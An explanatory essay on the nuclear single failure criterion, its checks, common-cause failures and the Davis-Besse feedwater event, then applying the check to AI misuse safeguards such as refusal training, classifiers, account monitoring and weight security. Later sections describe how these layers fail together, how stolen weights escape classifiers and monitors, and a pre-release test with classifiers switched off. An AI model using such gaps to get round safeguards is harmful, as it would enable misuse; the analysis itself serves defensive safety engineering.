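# The nuclear single failure criterion as a template for redundant AI safeguards

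## What the nuclear rule requires and how engineers check it

The single failure criterion is a design rule that requires a nuclear power plant's safety functions to still work after any one failure in the equipment that performs them. A safety function is a task needed to prevent harm, such as shutting down the reactor or cooling its core. Writers on AI safety borrow the rule, usually under the names "defence in depth" or "no single point of failure", because AI developers also put several imperfect safeguards around a model and need a way to tell whether losing one would matter.

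### The US and international texts

The Atomic Energy Commission's *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants* made the rule part of US regulation, as Appendix A to 10 CFR 50 (Part 50 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations). The Commission, then the US nuclear regulator, had published a draft in July 1967, and the final version has 55 criteria. It defines a single failure as an occurrence that leaves a component unable to perform its intended safety functions. "Multiple failures resulting from a single occurrence" also count as one failure. If a leaking pipe shorts out two pumps in the same room, for example, that is a single failure, and the plant must be able to manage without either pump.

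Individual criteria apply the definition to particular systems. Criterion 17 requires the on-site electric power supplies, including batteries, to be able to do their job "assuming a single failure". Criterion 21 requires that no single failure disable the protection system, which consists of the instruments and logic that sense an accident and start the response. Criterion 35 applies the same requirement to emergency core cooling, which sends water to the core after a pipe break.

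Redundancy means having more ways to perform a function than are needed. Each redundant set of equipment is called a train. Independence means that the failure of one item does not make the failure of another more likely, and engineers pursue it by using separate rooms, isolated circuits and separate data links. Diversity means performing one function in different ways, so that a single flaw is less likely to defeat them all. For example, Criterion 26 requires two independent systems for controlling the nuclear reaction, built on different design principles, one of which must use control rods.

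Defence in depth is a wider idea than any of these. It means successive layers of protection, from steady normal operation to off-site emergency planning, each meant to hold if an earlier one fails. The single failure criterion is a test applied within a layer, usually one particular layer. *Assessing Regulatory Requirements and Guidelines for the Single Failure Criterion* (Basic and Vrbanic, 2015), written for the Canadian regulator, compares the rules of eight countries and three international sets of requirements. It reports that analysts in Canada apply the criterion at the third of the five levels of defence in depth, which deals with design basis accidents, and not at the second or fourth. (Engineers design a plant to withstand a set of events and conditions, called the design basis, and show that it can.) A plant can therefore have many layers and still fail the criterion in one of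 them.

The US definition separates active components from passive ones. An active component, like a pump or a switch, has to move or change state to do its job. A passive one, like a pipe or a tank, only has to stay intact. A system passes if it survives the failure of any single active component while all the passive ones work, and also the failure of any single passive component while all the active ones work. For electric systems, the designer must always assume passive failures can happen. For fluid systems, the Commission wrote in a footnote that the conditions for considering passive failures were "under development". They are still under development more than fifty years later, according to the same footnote in CustomsMobile's *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, a copy of the regulation last checked for updates in August 2026.

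Outside the US, the usual reference is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) standard *Safety of Nuclear Power Plants* (SSR-2/1), which many states adopt in their own regulations. Requirement 25 of the 2012 edition applies the criterion "to each safety group incorporated in the plant design". Paragraph 5.39 includes spurious action as a mode of failure, so the analyst has to consider a valve that closes without a command as well as one that fails to close on command. Paragraph 5.40 requires designers to account for passive failures too, unless they can justify with high confidence that the failure is very unlikely and that the initiating event would not affect the component's function. The 2016 revision keeps Requirement 25 as it was and changes a few words of paragraph 5.39.

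A "safety group" is all the equipment that has to act in response to one particular initiating event, meaning an event that makes the safety function necessary. Basic and Vrbanic point out that the standard uses the term only in this one requirement and leaves its definition to a separate IAEA glossary. On their reading, a safety system performs one function, such as removing heat from the core, while a safety group includes the several systems needed after a large pipe break. Because the rule applies to the group rather than to each system, a system with no spare of its own can still be acceptable if another system in the group can do the same job. The European Utility Requirements, a specification that power companies wrote for new reactors, allow this.

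### The check, step by step

The analyst first chooses an initiating event from the design basis. A standard one is the loss-of-coolant accident, in which a pipe breaks and the reactor loses water faster than its normal make-up system can replace it. The US definition covers breaks up to a complete break of the largest pipe in the coolant system. Several sets of rules, including the Japanese and European ones, also require the analyst to assume that the plant has lost grid power.

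Next the analyst names the safety function and sets the minimum level needed, such as a certain flow of water into the core. The analyst then lists everything that must work to produce that flow. Besides the pumps and valves, this includes the sensors, the logic that starts the pumps, their electricity and the water that cools their motors. The IAEA standard has a separate requirement for these support systems, because one failed supply could otherwise disable several redundant trains at once.

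Engineers can identify some faults on paper that no test or alarm would reveal, such as a defect in a valve that nobody ever exercises. Such a fault could have been present for years, so the analyst assumes that it is and counts the single failure in addition to it. Canada's regulations state this explicitly. Basic and Vrbanic found that most of the others do not address it directly, and the European Utility Requirements seem to take the more lenient approach of treating an unrevealed old fault as one candidate for the single failure.

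The analyst then adds any damage the event causes. A ruptured pipe can whip and hit nearby equipment, or spray steam over cables. If one train delivers its water through that pipe, the train may run normally but provide no cooling.

The analyst then applies the single failure, a step that China's design code describes most plainly. The analyst fails one element of the safety group, along with anything else that fails as a result, checks whether the function survives, restores the element and repeats the test for each remaining element. The analyst never assumes more than one random failure at a time. The analysis also covers when the failure occurs. The Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association (WENRA) asks for the most unfavourable moment and configuration, and Canada's rules place the failure either before the event or at any time while the plant still needs the function. If the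 function survives the worst of these cases, the safety group passes for that initiating event, and the analyst repeats the process for another event.

Whether engineers must consider a passive failure in this search depends on the country and the time since the event. Japanese guidelines require them to consider only active failures in the short term, and either an active or a passive failure in the long term. The European Utility Requirements do not count a leak in a fluid system as credible during the first 24 hours. Check valves, which let water flow one way only, do not fit neatly into either category. The same document requires designers to assume that a check valve fails if it has to change position, unless there is good evidence that this is too pessimistic.

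### A worked example with trains

Suppose a safety function needs a certain flow of cooling water, which we can call 100%. A designer might provide two trains that can each deliver 100%, or three or four trains that can each deliver 50%.

| Design | All trains working | After one failure | One train in maintenance, then one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 trains of 100% | 200% | 100% | 0% |
| 3 trains of 50% | 150% | 100% | 50% |
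| 4 trains of 50% | 200% | 150% | 100% |

Two trains of 100% capacity, three of 50%, and four of 50% all survive one failure. With one train already in maintenance, only the four-train design survives a further failure. The number of failures a design can survive depends on how many trains it has beyond the number needed. If the function needs *n* trains, *n* + 1 trains survive one loss and *n* + 2 survive two. Two trains of 100% and three of 50% are both *n* + 1 designs, and four of 50% is *n* + 2. Total installed capacity is a poor guide, since two trains of 100% and four of 50% both add up to 200%.

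The table assumes that each failure removes one train and that the initiating event removes none. The results change if either assumption is wrong. If the two 100% trains share a single cooling-water pump for their motors, losing that pump cuts the flow from 200% to zero. Under the US definition this is one failure, so the design does not comply. If the initiating event is a break in the line that one train feeds, the event removes that train and the single failure removes another. This leaves the two-train design with no flow and the three-train design with half the flow it needs. The four-train design still delivers 100%, but only if no train was in maintenance when the pipe broke.

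### Maintenance and allowed outage times

Trains need maintenance, and a plant may run for months between shutdowns. One solution is an extra train. Basic and Vrbanic give four trains of 50% and three of 100% as typical *n* + 2 arrangements. They note that the choice is partly economic, because the additional equipment costs money but the owner does not have to reduce power or shut down for a long repair.

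Finland's regulations define two criteria, N+1 and N+2. N+1 is the ordinary single failure rule, while N+2 requires the function to survive one failure while any other component is out of operation for repair or maintenance. The systems that remove heat from a reactor after shutdown must jointly meet N+2. The plant also needs a different kind of system for the same task, and that system must meet N+1.

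Most regulators accept fewer trains and instead set an allowed outage time, the period within which a crew must finish a repair or test. If the work overruns, the operators may have to reduce power or shut the reactor down. The reasoning goes back to the IAEA's *Application of the Single Failure Criterion* (1990), which the agency has since withdrawn without a replacement, although Canada's rules still refer to it. As Basic and Vrbanic summarise the guide, if one more failure during the work would defeat the safety function, the work is permissible only for a relatively short period, unless the operator takes special measures. Longer work is acceptable if the function could survive a single failure during it or if another system can stand in, but there should still be a reasonable limit.

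A rough calculation shows why the length of a repair matters. Basic and Vrbanic use a rule of thumb that a train with a motor-driven pump fails about 1 time in 100 when needed. If two such trains fail independently, both fail 1 time in 10,000. While one is out for repair, the chance of losing the function is 1 in 100, which is a hundred times higher. Three days of repair then carry about as much risk as 300 days of normal running. (The independence is an assumption, and it would not hold for a common-cause failure, in which one shared cause disables several components.) Designers of Sizewell B, a British reactor, worked to guidelines that limited this kind of increase. For a cooling system with a permitted unreliability between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000, maintenance should not increase the unreliability by more than a factor of ten at any moment. The hundredfold increase in the two-train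 example would far exceed that limit.

Engineers long set allowed outage times by judgement, as a task group at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission acknowledged in 1983. Since the mid-1980s the Commission has accepted changes to these times based partly on probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how often combinations of failures would lead to an accident. Finland requires such an assessment, which must consider whether shutting the reactor down to fix a fault could be riskier than fixing it with the reactor running.

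National rules differ on what else the check has to include, so two plants can both meet the single failure criterion after passing rather different tests. The British principle covers any "normally permissible state of plant availability", so the analysis must account for maintenance. Canada also starts from the worst permissible configuration, but lists exceptions for testing and maintenance. One exception is for work that takes less time than the plant would have before it needed the function, as with spent fuel pool cooling, because the water heats up slowly. Rules also differ on human error. The European Utility Requirements exclude a mistake by a single operator from the definition of a single failure, whereas the Russian rule for shutdown systems mentions human error alongside the criterion.

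### The N-1 rule in power grids

Electricity grid engineers use the same test under the name N-1. The grid must still be able to supply its customers after losing any single major element, such as a generator, a transformer or a transmission line. N here is the number of elements installed, whereas in Finland's N+1 it is the number that the function needs.

Planners also treat linked failures as the nuclear definition does. When one fault causes protective relays to disconnect several units, planners count the whole group as one loss. They treat a scheduled outage as part of the test's starting condition, not as a loss.

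A reactor designer can do the analysis for a fixed layout, but a grid's demand, generation and available lines change through the day, so control centres repeat the check on the running network. Software simulates the loss of one element at a time, recalculates the power flows and warns the operators if, say, losing one line would overload another by 10%. The results have to arrive within minutes, before changes in the network make them out of date. By the 1990s a large interconnected system already had many thousands of possible single losses and millions of possible pairs, so engineers test mostly single losses and use judgement to pick a few pairs.

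That judgement also limits which failures planners consider. In continental Europe, they class the loss of one line or one generator as normal, and the loss of two generators or a double-circuit line as exceptional but still credible. They do not plan for the loss of an entire substation, because it is rare and its effects are hard to predict. For critical areas such as a city centre, planners sometimes require the grid to survive two or three simultaneous losses. Where peak load is well above about 70% of capacity, even this requirement may not make the grid reliable enough, and planners then consider the probabilities of the individual failures.

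## What a passed check misses

A plant that passes the single failure check can still lose a safety function. The analyst assumes only one element fails at a time, so a pass doesn't show that the plant can withstand two unrelated failures in the same event. It also doesn't rule out a common-cause failure if nobody knew about the shared cause at the time. Common-cause failure is usually the bigger problem, because adding more trains of the same kind does little to prevent it.

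### Shared causes and the rules that deal with them

The US definition counts linked failures from one occurrence as a single failure, but an analyst can apply it only to links they know about. Two valves with the same wrong setting look separate and working on a drawing. The analyst assumes that one fails, concludes that the other still works, and passes the design.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had listed this problem as an open safety issue by 1978. *Item C-13* began with a concern from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), the expert panel that advises the Commission, that identical components could fail together in identical conditions. The item later grew to include sensors shared by the normal controls and the protection system, and failures that spread from one component to the next. The NRC accepted that applying the single failure criterion could not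 predict how likely such failures were or what they would lead to.

Other rules deal with many of the shared errors. Appendix B to Part 50 sets quality assurance requirements for design, manufacture, construction and testing. The NRC expected its maintenance rule to help reveal shared maintenance errors by having plant owners monitor failure rates. For digital controls, NRC's *Guidance for Evaluation of Defense in Depth and Diversity* (2024) addresses hidden design defects, such as a software bug present in every train. A plant's protection against shared errors therefore depends on how well people carry out these programmes, and the single failure check does not measure that.

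### The loss of feedwater at Davis-Besse

Davis-Besse is a pressurised water reactor on Lake Erie in Ohio. Hot water from the reactor passes through two steam generators, where it boils a separate supply of water, called feedwater, into steam that drives the turbine. The fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown, and the steam generators are the preferred way to remove it, so they still need feedwater. If the main pumps stop, an auxiliary feedwater system takes over. In 1985 this system had two trains, each with a pump driven by a steam turbine, and either pump alone could supply enough water.

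The NRC's *Loss of Main and Auxiliary Feedwater Event at the Davis-Besse Plant* (1985) reconstructs the event from plant records and interviews. At 1:35 a.m. on June 9, with the reactor at 90% power, one of the two main feedwater pumps ran too fast and stopped. The reactor shut down automatically 30 seconds later. Two valves in the main steam lines then closed, probably because of a false signal, and cut off the steam that drove the other main pump. By about 1:40, main feedwater had stopped flowing and the water in the steam generators was boiling away.

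An operator tried to start the auxiliary system slightly early, as his training encouraged. On a back panel with two columns of five buttons, he had to press the fourth pair, for low water level. He pressed the top pair instead, for low steam pressure. Low pressure can mean that a steam line has broken, so the control system isolated both steam generators, as designed. This closed the valve through which each auxiliary train delivered its water.

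Less than 40 seconds later, both auxiliary pumps had also stopped because their turbines ran too fast. The plant's owner, Toledo Edison, concluded that steam had probably condensed in the long supply pipes. Slugs of hot water would then have reached the turbines, flashed into steam and sped them up.

The shift supervisor noticed that the wrong buttons had been pressed and corrected the mistake within about a minute. The two valves should then have reopened, but neither did. Each valve had a switch that stopped its motor under heavy load, and a bypass that disabled the switch while the valve started to open. On both valves the bypass probably ended too early, so the motor stopped before it could open the valve against the pressure.

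The NRC counted three common-cause failures of the auxiliary system (the wrong buttons, the pumps and the stuck valves). Any one of them would have stopped both trains until someone corrected it. The investigators concluded that the operator's mistake would have had no significant effect without the equipment faults.

Operators ran to locked rooms to open the valves and restart the pumps by hand. The assistant shift supervisor went to prepare a small electric pump normally used for startup. He opened four valves and put fuses back in its circuit in about 4 minutes, a job that had taken colleagues 15 to 20 minutes in a walk-through. The startup pump began delivering water at about 1:51, and both auxiliary trains were working by 1:55. The plant had been without feedwater for nearly 12 minutes, and both steam generators had essentially boiled dry. The event caused no major damage and no abnormal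 release of radioactivity. An earlier analysis had estimated, on conservative assumptions, that the core would begin to uncover after about 37 minutes if nobody acted.

One of the stuck valves had failed to reopen in March 1984. Toledo Edison's engineers found no cause, changed a different setting and tested the valve with no pressure difference across it. It worked, so they returned it to service. After the 1985 event, they tested both valves with a pressure difference of about 1,050 pounds per square inch. One failed to open in one of three tests, and the other failed twice in a row. The NRC concluded that straightforward tests could have revealed the probable causes of the valve and pump failures, but that apparently nobody had ever run them. A single failure check would have left these faults out because they were detectable in principle, but the plant's tests did not detect them.

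Protecting one kind of redundancy can weaken another, as happened with the startup pump. Until January 1985, operators could start it with a single switch in the control room. The plant then isolated it because its pipes, which were not built to withstand earthquakes, ran through the auxiliary pump rooms and could have damaged the equipment there if they broke. Isolating the pump protected the two similar trains from a shared hazard, but it made the only pump that did not need steam much harder to use.

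Davis-Besse is an imperfect example of a passed check because the NRC found that the auxiliary system and its controls did not meet the single failure criterion for every design basis accident. After a steam line break, for instance, one stuck valve could have kept water from reaching the undamaged steam generator. A second valve in parallel would have fixed that violation, but one of the same model with the same wrong setting would probably also have stuck on June 9.

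### The beta-factor model

Engineers can estimate how much shared causes reduce the value of redundancy. The simplest method, the beta-factor model, takes the probability Q that a train fails when needed and splits it into two parts. A share β of the failures comes from causes common to all the trains, and the rest are independent. Two trains then fail together with a probability of about

((1 − β)Q)² + βQ.

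The first term is the chance that both trains fail independently, and the second is the chance that a shared cause disables both. With Q = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the first term is 0.000081 and the second is 0.001. The total is about 0.0011, roughly eleven times the 0.0001 that full independence would give.

| Identical trains, one needed | Chance that all fail, if independent | Chance that all fail, with β = 0.1 |
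|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 0.00108 |
| 3 | 0.000001 | 0.00100 |

If failures were independent, a third train would make losing the function a hundred times less likely. With β = 0.1, it reduces the probability by only about 7%, because the shared term does not change. Halving β to 0.05 helps far more, cutting the two-train probability to about 0.0006. A third train of a different design could do better still. If it also failed 1 time in 100 and shared no causes with the first two, the chance of losing all three would be about 0.00001. Sharing no causes is a strong assumption, however, because even a different pump may depend on the same power supply or maintenance crew.

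Even if only 1% of failures were shared (β = 0.01), two trains would fail together about 0.02% of the time, twice the rate if their failures were independent.

The model also changes the earlier maintenance calculation. With β = 0.1, taking one of two trains out of service makes losing the function about nine times more likely, rather than a hundred times. Three days of repair therefore carry about as much risk as 28 days of normal running, rather than 300. The ratio is smaller because normal running is riskier than the independent calculation suggested, not because the repair is safer.

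The result for the third train comes partly from the model's assumption that a shared cause always disables every train. In practice, a bad repair might affect only two of three pumps. The NRC's risk assessment handbook therefore also covers the alpha-factor and multiple Greek letter models, which use more parameters to distinguish the loss of two trains from the loss of three or more. These models need more data, and little may be available for a new design.

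Shared causes also play a large role in risk estimates for whole plants. For the safety issue "Actions to Reduce Common-Cause Failures", NRC staff set the common-cause terms to zero in five plant risk studies and recalculated core damage frequency, the expected number of core damage accidents per reactor per year. The frequency fell by 12% at Peach Bottom, 59% at LaSalle, and 34% on average. These figures are rough, because no plant could eliminate every shared cause and the studies did not model all of them. The NRC later built a database of common-cause events that occurred from 1980 to 1995, and it closed the issue in 1999 without new requirements.

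### The added rules and the 2005 review

In 2005 NRC staff examined whether an approach based on risk assessment could replace the single failure criterion. The advisory committee, ACRS, reviewed their work in a letter, *Draft Commission Paper on "Risk-Informed Alternatives to the Single Failure Criterion"* (2005). The committee credited the criterion with generally producing robust designs, because engineers must study a design's weaknesses systematically to find the worst single failure. But it found that the criterion had not always made safety systems reliable enough. Redundancy alone may not prevent common-cause failures, several independent failures, failures of support systems, damage to equipment that shares a location, or multiple human errors.

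The committee pointed to three places where the NRC had added requirements for redundancy or diversity:

- The station blackout rule deals with the loss of all alternating-current power, including the plant's own emergency supply. A plant must be able to withstand this for a specified time and then recover.
- Another rule covers an expected disturbance, such as a pump stopping, in which the reactor fails to shut down. Engineers call this an "anticipated transient without scram", a scram being a rapid shutdown.
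- After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the NRC required pressurised water reactors to make their auxiliary feedwater systems more available.

The NRC added the first two rules after operating experience and risk studies showed dangers outside the original design basis. Each rule addresses a particular combination of failures, so an unfamiliar combination may have no rule until an incident or a risk study reveals it.

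The letter also reported that the criterion can require redundancy where it does little good. NRC staff had used standard plant risk models to test the effect of reducing redundancy in different systems. Core damage frequency rose a lot for some systems and hardly changed for others, with the effect varying about a hundredfold. The criterion can't distinguish these cases because it only tests whether a system survives one failure. It can also make engineers work on accidents so rare that they contribute little risk.

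The staff had sketched three alternatives to continuing case-by-case changes. One would use the estimated frequency of accident sequences to decide which failures designers must assume, and could add failures to the current set as well as remove them. Another would rank systems by their importance to safety and relax the redundancy requirements for the less important ones. The third would have plant owners choose a reliability target for each safety function and show by risk assessment that the plant met it. Functions needed often would require more redundancy and diversity than those needed rarely. The third approach would address reliability directly, but the ACRS noted that regulators would first have to define noncompliance with a target. The single failure criterion is easier to enforce, because an inspector can point to the component whose loss defeats the function.

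The committee agreed with the NRC staff that it was too early to choose. The staff's paper, *Risk-Informed and Performance-Based Alternatives to the Single-Failure Criterion*, came out in August 2005. In 2006 the NRC included the work in an early plan for a new set of reactor regulations, to be called Part 53.

### Part 53 and the July 2026 proposal

A version of Part 53, which is based on risk assessment, has been in force since April 2026. Applicants can still choose Part 50, which contains the general design criteria. Under Part 50, they have needed an exemption to depart from any of those criteria.

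In July 2026 the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* proposed to let applicants depart from the general design criteria without exemptions, and to add provisions for alternative acceptance criteria based on risk or performance. Its summary of the main changes does not mention the single failure criterion, and the only general design criterion it lists for rewording is Criterion 28, on reactivity limits. But Criteria 17, 21 and 35 all contain the single failure requirement, so an applicant could propose an alternative to it. The applicant would have to justify the change and show that the design kept adequate defence in depth and sufficient safety margins.

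Draft guidance issued with the proposal would also set a numerical boundary for the design basis. An initiating event would normally fall within it if its frequency, allowing for uncertainty, was at least 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. For events between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, analysts could use realistic assumptions and count on equipment outside the safety systems. They could ignore rarer events unless another regulation covered them. This boundary would affect which events receive the traditional conservative analysis, but an initiating event's frequency is only part of the risk. The Davis-Besse event began when a main feedwater pump stopped, which is not especially rare, and became dangerous because of the failures that followed.

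The NRC published the proposal on July 16 and set an August 31 deadline for comments, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026). The existing criteria apply until a final rule takes effect. NRC Chairman Ho Nieh said the proposal "strips out rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism" to speed the safe deployment of new reactors. The agency estimates that the whole package, most of which is unrelated to redundancy, would save it and the industry $1.86 billion. Supporters also argue that the existing criteria suit large water-cooled reactors better than newer designs, and that the NRC should not have to regulate by granting exemptions.

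In *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) supported the proposal at a high level. But it warned that such broad changes, made so quickly, could contain gaps and contradictions, and that removing prescriptive requirements could introduce new safety vulnerabilities.

The ACRS's most relevant objection is to a statement in the draft guidance that a plant complying with Part 50 inherently has adequate defence in depth. The committee accepted this for large water-cooled reactors. But the station blackout and failed-shutdown rules came from experience with those reactors and reflect their particular weaknesses. A design with a new coolant, or with closely integrated control and protection systems, could comply with both rules and still have a weakness that neither covers. The committee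 asked the NRC to clarify when compliance is enough, and to add guidance for assessing defence in depth separately when it isn't enough.

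## Applying the check to AI safeguards

AI safeguards are measures inside or around a model that are meant to prevent a given harm. The usual argument for having several comes from nuclear safety or a related field. Applying the single failure criterion to them goes further than that argument.

### Who uses the idea, and in what form

*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) starts from the NRC's principle that "no single layer, no matter how robust, is exclusively relied upon". It opens with the example of a bomber that broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, in 1961 and released two nuclear bombs, one of which began its detonation process. That bomb had four safety mechanisms. The fall disengaged one, the break-up of the aircraft disabled two more, and the fourth held. Under the nuclear definition, those three losses would count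 as one failure.

Ee and colleagues recommend independence, diversity and redundancy for AI, but advise against copying nuclear practice directly. Spare hardware is useful because engineers can estimate how often parts fail. Software failures tend to come from the system as a whole, so a spare copy helps less and the chance of failure is harder to estimate. AI systems also come in more designs than reactors and fail in more ways. Ee and colleagues suggest cybersecurity as a closer model, partly because its defenders also face people looking for weak points.

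Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, come closer to the rule itself. They list eight steps that engineers follow for critical systems, one of which includes the requirement that no single fault may cause a "catastrophic failure condition". Their example is civil aircraft rather than reactors, and they also cite the fatal Boeing 737 crashes in which the designers had not dealt with the failure of a single sensor. None of the company or national AI frameworks they examined mentioned diversity or defence in depth, but Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, later listed "defense in depth" among the criteria of its deployment standard, in May 2025.

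Other developers describe similar arrangements. For biological risks, OpenAI lists model training, detection, monitoring, enforcement, testing by experts who try to break the safeguards, and security controls. The discussion of defence in depth in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) cites Google DeepMind's outline of its approach to technical safety. In *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, Radpour (2026) objects that testing an AI agent on its own treats it as a "single point of failure". He prefers to measure the agent and its human colleague together, because even an imperfect agent can catch mistakes that a tired person misses, as long as the two tend to make different mistakes.

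*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, a 2025 paper by Collman, Rogero and Brewer for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), also uses the nuclear comparison to criticize five AI companies' safety frameworks. The three speak for themselves, not for MIRI. They point out that safety practices at nuclear plants are so redundant that operators can often recover even from several unprecedented failures. They make the comparison in a single sentence, and their main complaint is that the companies do not estimate total risk.

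Writing on AI rarely mentions the single failure criterion explicitly. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a joint paper by the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC), mentions it only in an annex note about a standard for reactor safety systems, and the paper is about using AI inside nuclear plants. Neither the criterion nor the grid engineers' N-1 rule has an established use for AI safeguards. Most authors mean the looser idea that a developer should not depend on one layer. A design with three layers satisfies that idea even if all three have to work, but it would fail the nuclear check.

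### The procedure

The nuclear procedure carries over to AI in six steps:

1. Name the harm and the safety function. The function should be narrow enough to test, for example stopping a model from giving serious help with biological weapons.
2. State the initiating events and the acceptable result. A harmful request from an ordinary account is one event. A request from a customer with special permissions is another, and so is the theft of the model.
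3. List the credited safeguards, which are the ones the safety argument relies on, and whatever they share. That could be a server, a policy document, a set of training examples, an account database or a team of reviewers.
4. Fail one safeguard, along with anything that stops working as a result.
5. Ask whether the rest still meet the target. Then restore the safeguard and repeat the test for the next one, and for each shared support.
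6. Record the result in the safety case, the structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use.

Current practice is weakest at the second step. According to Collman and colleagues, none of the five frameworks stated how much remaining risk the company would accept. Without that limit, the check can't produce a pass or a fail, because the remaining safeguards will nearly always do some good. Bloomfield and Rushby add that the developer of a general-purpose model often doesn't know where customers will use it. This is less of a problem for a hosted model, which runs on servers that the developer controls.

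The fourth step needs a definition of failure. A failed pump delivers no water, but an AI safeguard can fail partially, or only for some kinds of request. The simplest conservative choice is to assume that a failed safeguard provides no protection. An obvious outage may do little harm, since a hosted service can block every request until the safeguard is back. Silent failures are more dangerous, such as when a filter keeps running but classifies a whole category of harmful requests as harmless.

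### A misuse example

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the safeguards that the company introduced with Claude Opus 4. They add to Anthropic's existing practice of training its models to refuse dangerous requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The main addition is a set of classifiers, separate language models that read inputs and outputs in real time and block harmful material. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons. A second set of monitors reviews traffic afterwards. These can be more accurate because they have more time and computing power, but they can't intervene immediately.

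A monitor that works after the fact can still prevent harm if the harm takes long enough. The experts Anthropic consulted thought that most of the danger lay in help with slow processes that need repeated interactions. In this example, an "attempt" therefore means one person's whole effort to get such help, and account monitoring succeeds if the developer closes the account in time. Anthropic also pays outsiders to report weaknesses, checks public forums for them, and retrains its classifiers when it finds one. Like a nuclear plant's testing and repair programme, these measures keep the safeguards working, so they are not counted here as stopping an attempt.

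These numbers are illustrative and do not come from Anthropic. Suppose a hosted model faces 10,000 harmful attempts in a year and the developer will accept at most 2 successes on average. Suppose also that refusal training, the classifier and account monitoring each miss 5% of attempts, and that their misses are independent.

| Safeguards working | Attempts that get past them | Average successes in 10,000 | Target met? |
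|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.0125% | 1.25 | Yes |
| Any two | 0.25% | 25 | No |
| Any one | 5% | 500 | No |

The complete system meets the target but fails the check, because if any one safeguard fails, the other two let through 25 attempts on average. The developer could fix this by adding a fourth independent safeguard that also misses 5%, so that three would remain after a failure. The developer could instead improve all three safeguards until each missed no more than about 1.4%, so that any two would let through just under 2 attempts on average.

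This check treats the target as an average. If the developer instead meant that there must never be more than 2 successes in a year, an average of 1.25 would not be good enough, because the chance of 3 or more successes would still be about 13% with all three safeguards working.

Safeguards won't all be equally good, and the overall miss rate can hide the difference. Suppose refusal training misses 10% of attempts, the classifier 0.5% and monitoring 25%. Together they still let through 1.25 in 10,000. Losing monitoring raises that to 5, losing refusal training to 12.5, and losing the classifier to 250. Losing the best safeguard does the most damage, and a developer who improves only the classifier makes the system more dependent on it.

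### Partial layers and full-capacity trains

A nuclear train with 100% capacity can perform the whole safety function, but none of the three AI safeguards could meet the target alone. They work in series, each catching some of what the others miss, and the design meets the target only because their miss rates multiply.

Writers on AI safety use "defence in depth" for both full-capacity trains and partial layers. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* calls safety techniques redundant when "each one is meant to be sufficient to ensure safety", which is the definition of a full-capacity train. Anthropic described its planned safeguards as four layers, each designed to catch misuse that might get through the earlier ones. These are partial layers, and the description does not specify how many of them the target requires.

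The capacity of a partial layer can be calculated much like a pump's. Cutting 10,000 attempts to 2 successes requires a 5,000-fold reduction. A layer that misses 5% of attempts gives a 20-fold reduction, two such layers give a 400-fold reduction, and three give an 8,000-fold reduction. On a logarithmic scale, where reductions add instead of multiplying, each layer provides about 35% of what the function needs.

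| Design | All working | After one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 2 full-capacity trains | 200% | 100% |
| 3 layers that each miss 5% | 106% | 70% |
| 4 layers that each miss 5% | 141% | 106% |

The three-layer design therefore has no spare. In the nuclear notation, it has *n* safeguards but needs *n* + 1 to pass. To count as a full-capacity train, a single AI safeguard would have to miss no more than 2 attempts in 10,000. The layers' percentages also depend on the layers missing attempts independently. If two layers tend to miss the same attempts, the second adds less than 35%, whereas a full-capacity train still provides 100% whenever it works.

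### Failures that remove several layers

Suppose the classifier and the account monitor both read their list of prohibited topics from the same file, and an engineer deletes a topic by mistake. Both keep running but miss requests on that topic. This is a single failure in the nuclear sense, and it leaves only refusal training, which lets through 500 of 10,000 attempts. Even if the error affects just 1% of the year's attempts, the average number of successes rises from 1.25 to about 6.2, three times the target. Adding a second classifier that reads the same file would not help.

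Standardisation can create a similar link. Anthropic keeps its classifiers consistent across its own service and the other companies' platforms that offer its models. This avoids leaving one platform with weaker protection, but a defect in a classifier would be present on all of them.

Anthropic exempts vetted organisations from certain classifier actions, because legitimate research can overlap with harmful uses, and continues to monitor them. This is like having a safety train out of service for maintenance, so the analyst should start with the classifier already missing and then assume that something else fails. If vetting compensates for the missing classifier, it becomes a credited safeguard too, and the analyst has to ask what happens if the company approves the wrong customer.

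The most serious dependency the safeguards share is the security of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Someone who obtains the weights can run the model on other computers, where neither the classifier nor the account monitor operates. The model would still have its refusal training, but that person can retrain the model, so a cautious analyst would not count on this safeguard either. All 10,000 attempts could then succeed, and the developer would have no accounts to close and no way to recover the weights.

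Anthropic treats the theft of model weights under a separate security standard, aimed at non-state attackers. Its measures include limits on how fast data can leave the company's systems and a requirement that two people authorise certain actions. A developer could reasonably treat theft as a separate initiating event, with its own safety function and check. A developer that left theft out of both checks would need to justify the omission in the way the IAEA standard requires for ignoring a passive failure.

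### Testing with one layer removed

A developer can do part of the check on a real system by switching off a safeguard. SecureBio, an organisation that assesses biological risks, did this with OpenAI's latest flagship model before its release in November 2026. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) compares versions of the model with different safeguards. With the biological classifiers off, the first version refused only 2.1% of requests on one benchmark of hazardous tasks. Earlier pre-release models had refused all of them. After SecureBio reported the result, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request with the classifiers still off.

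Every version with its full safeguards refused all the requests before and after the fix, so a test of the complete system would have given a perfect score each time and missed the fault. SecureBio says the model's own refusals still matter because someone might get past the classifiers, or the developer might disable them for trusted users. The fixed version passed this benchmark, but a set of test requests is easier to withstand than a person who keeps trying.

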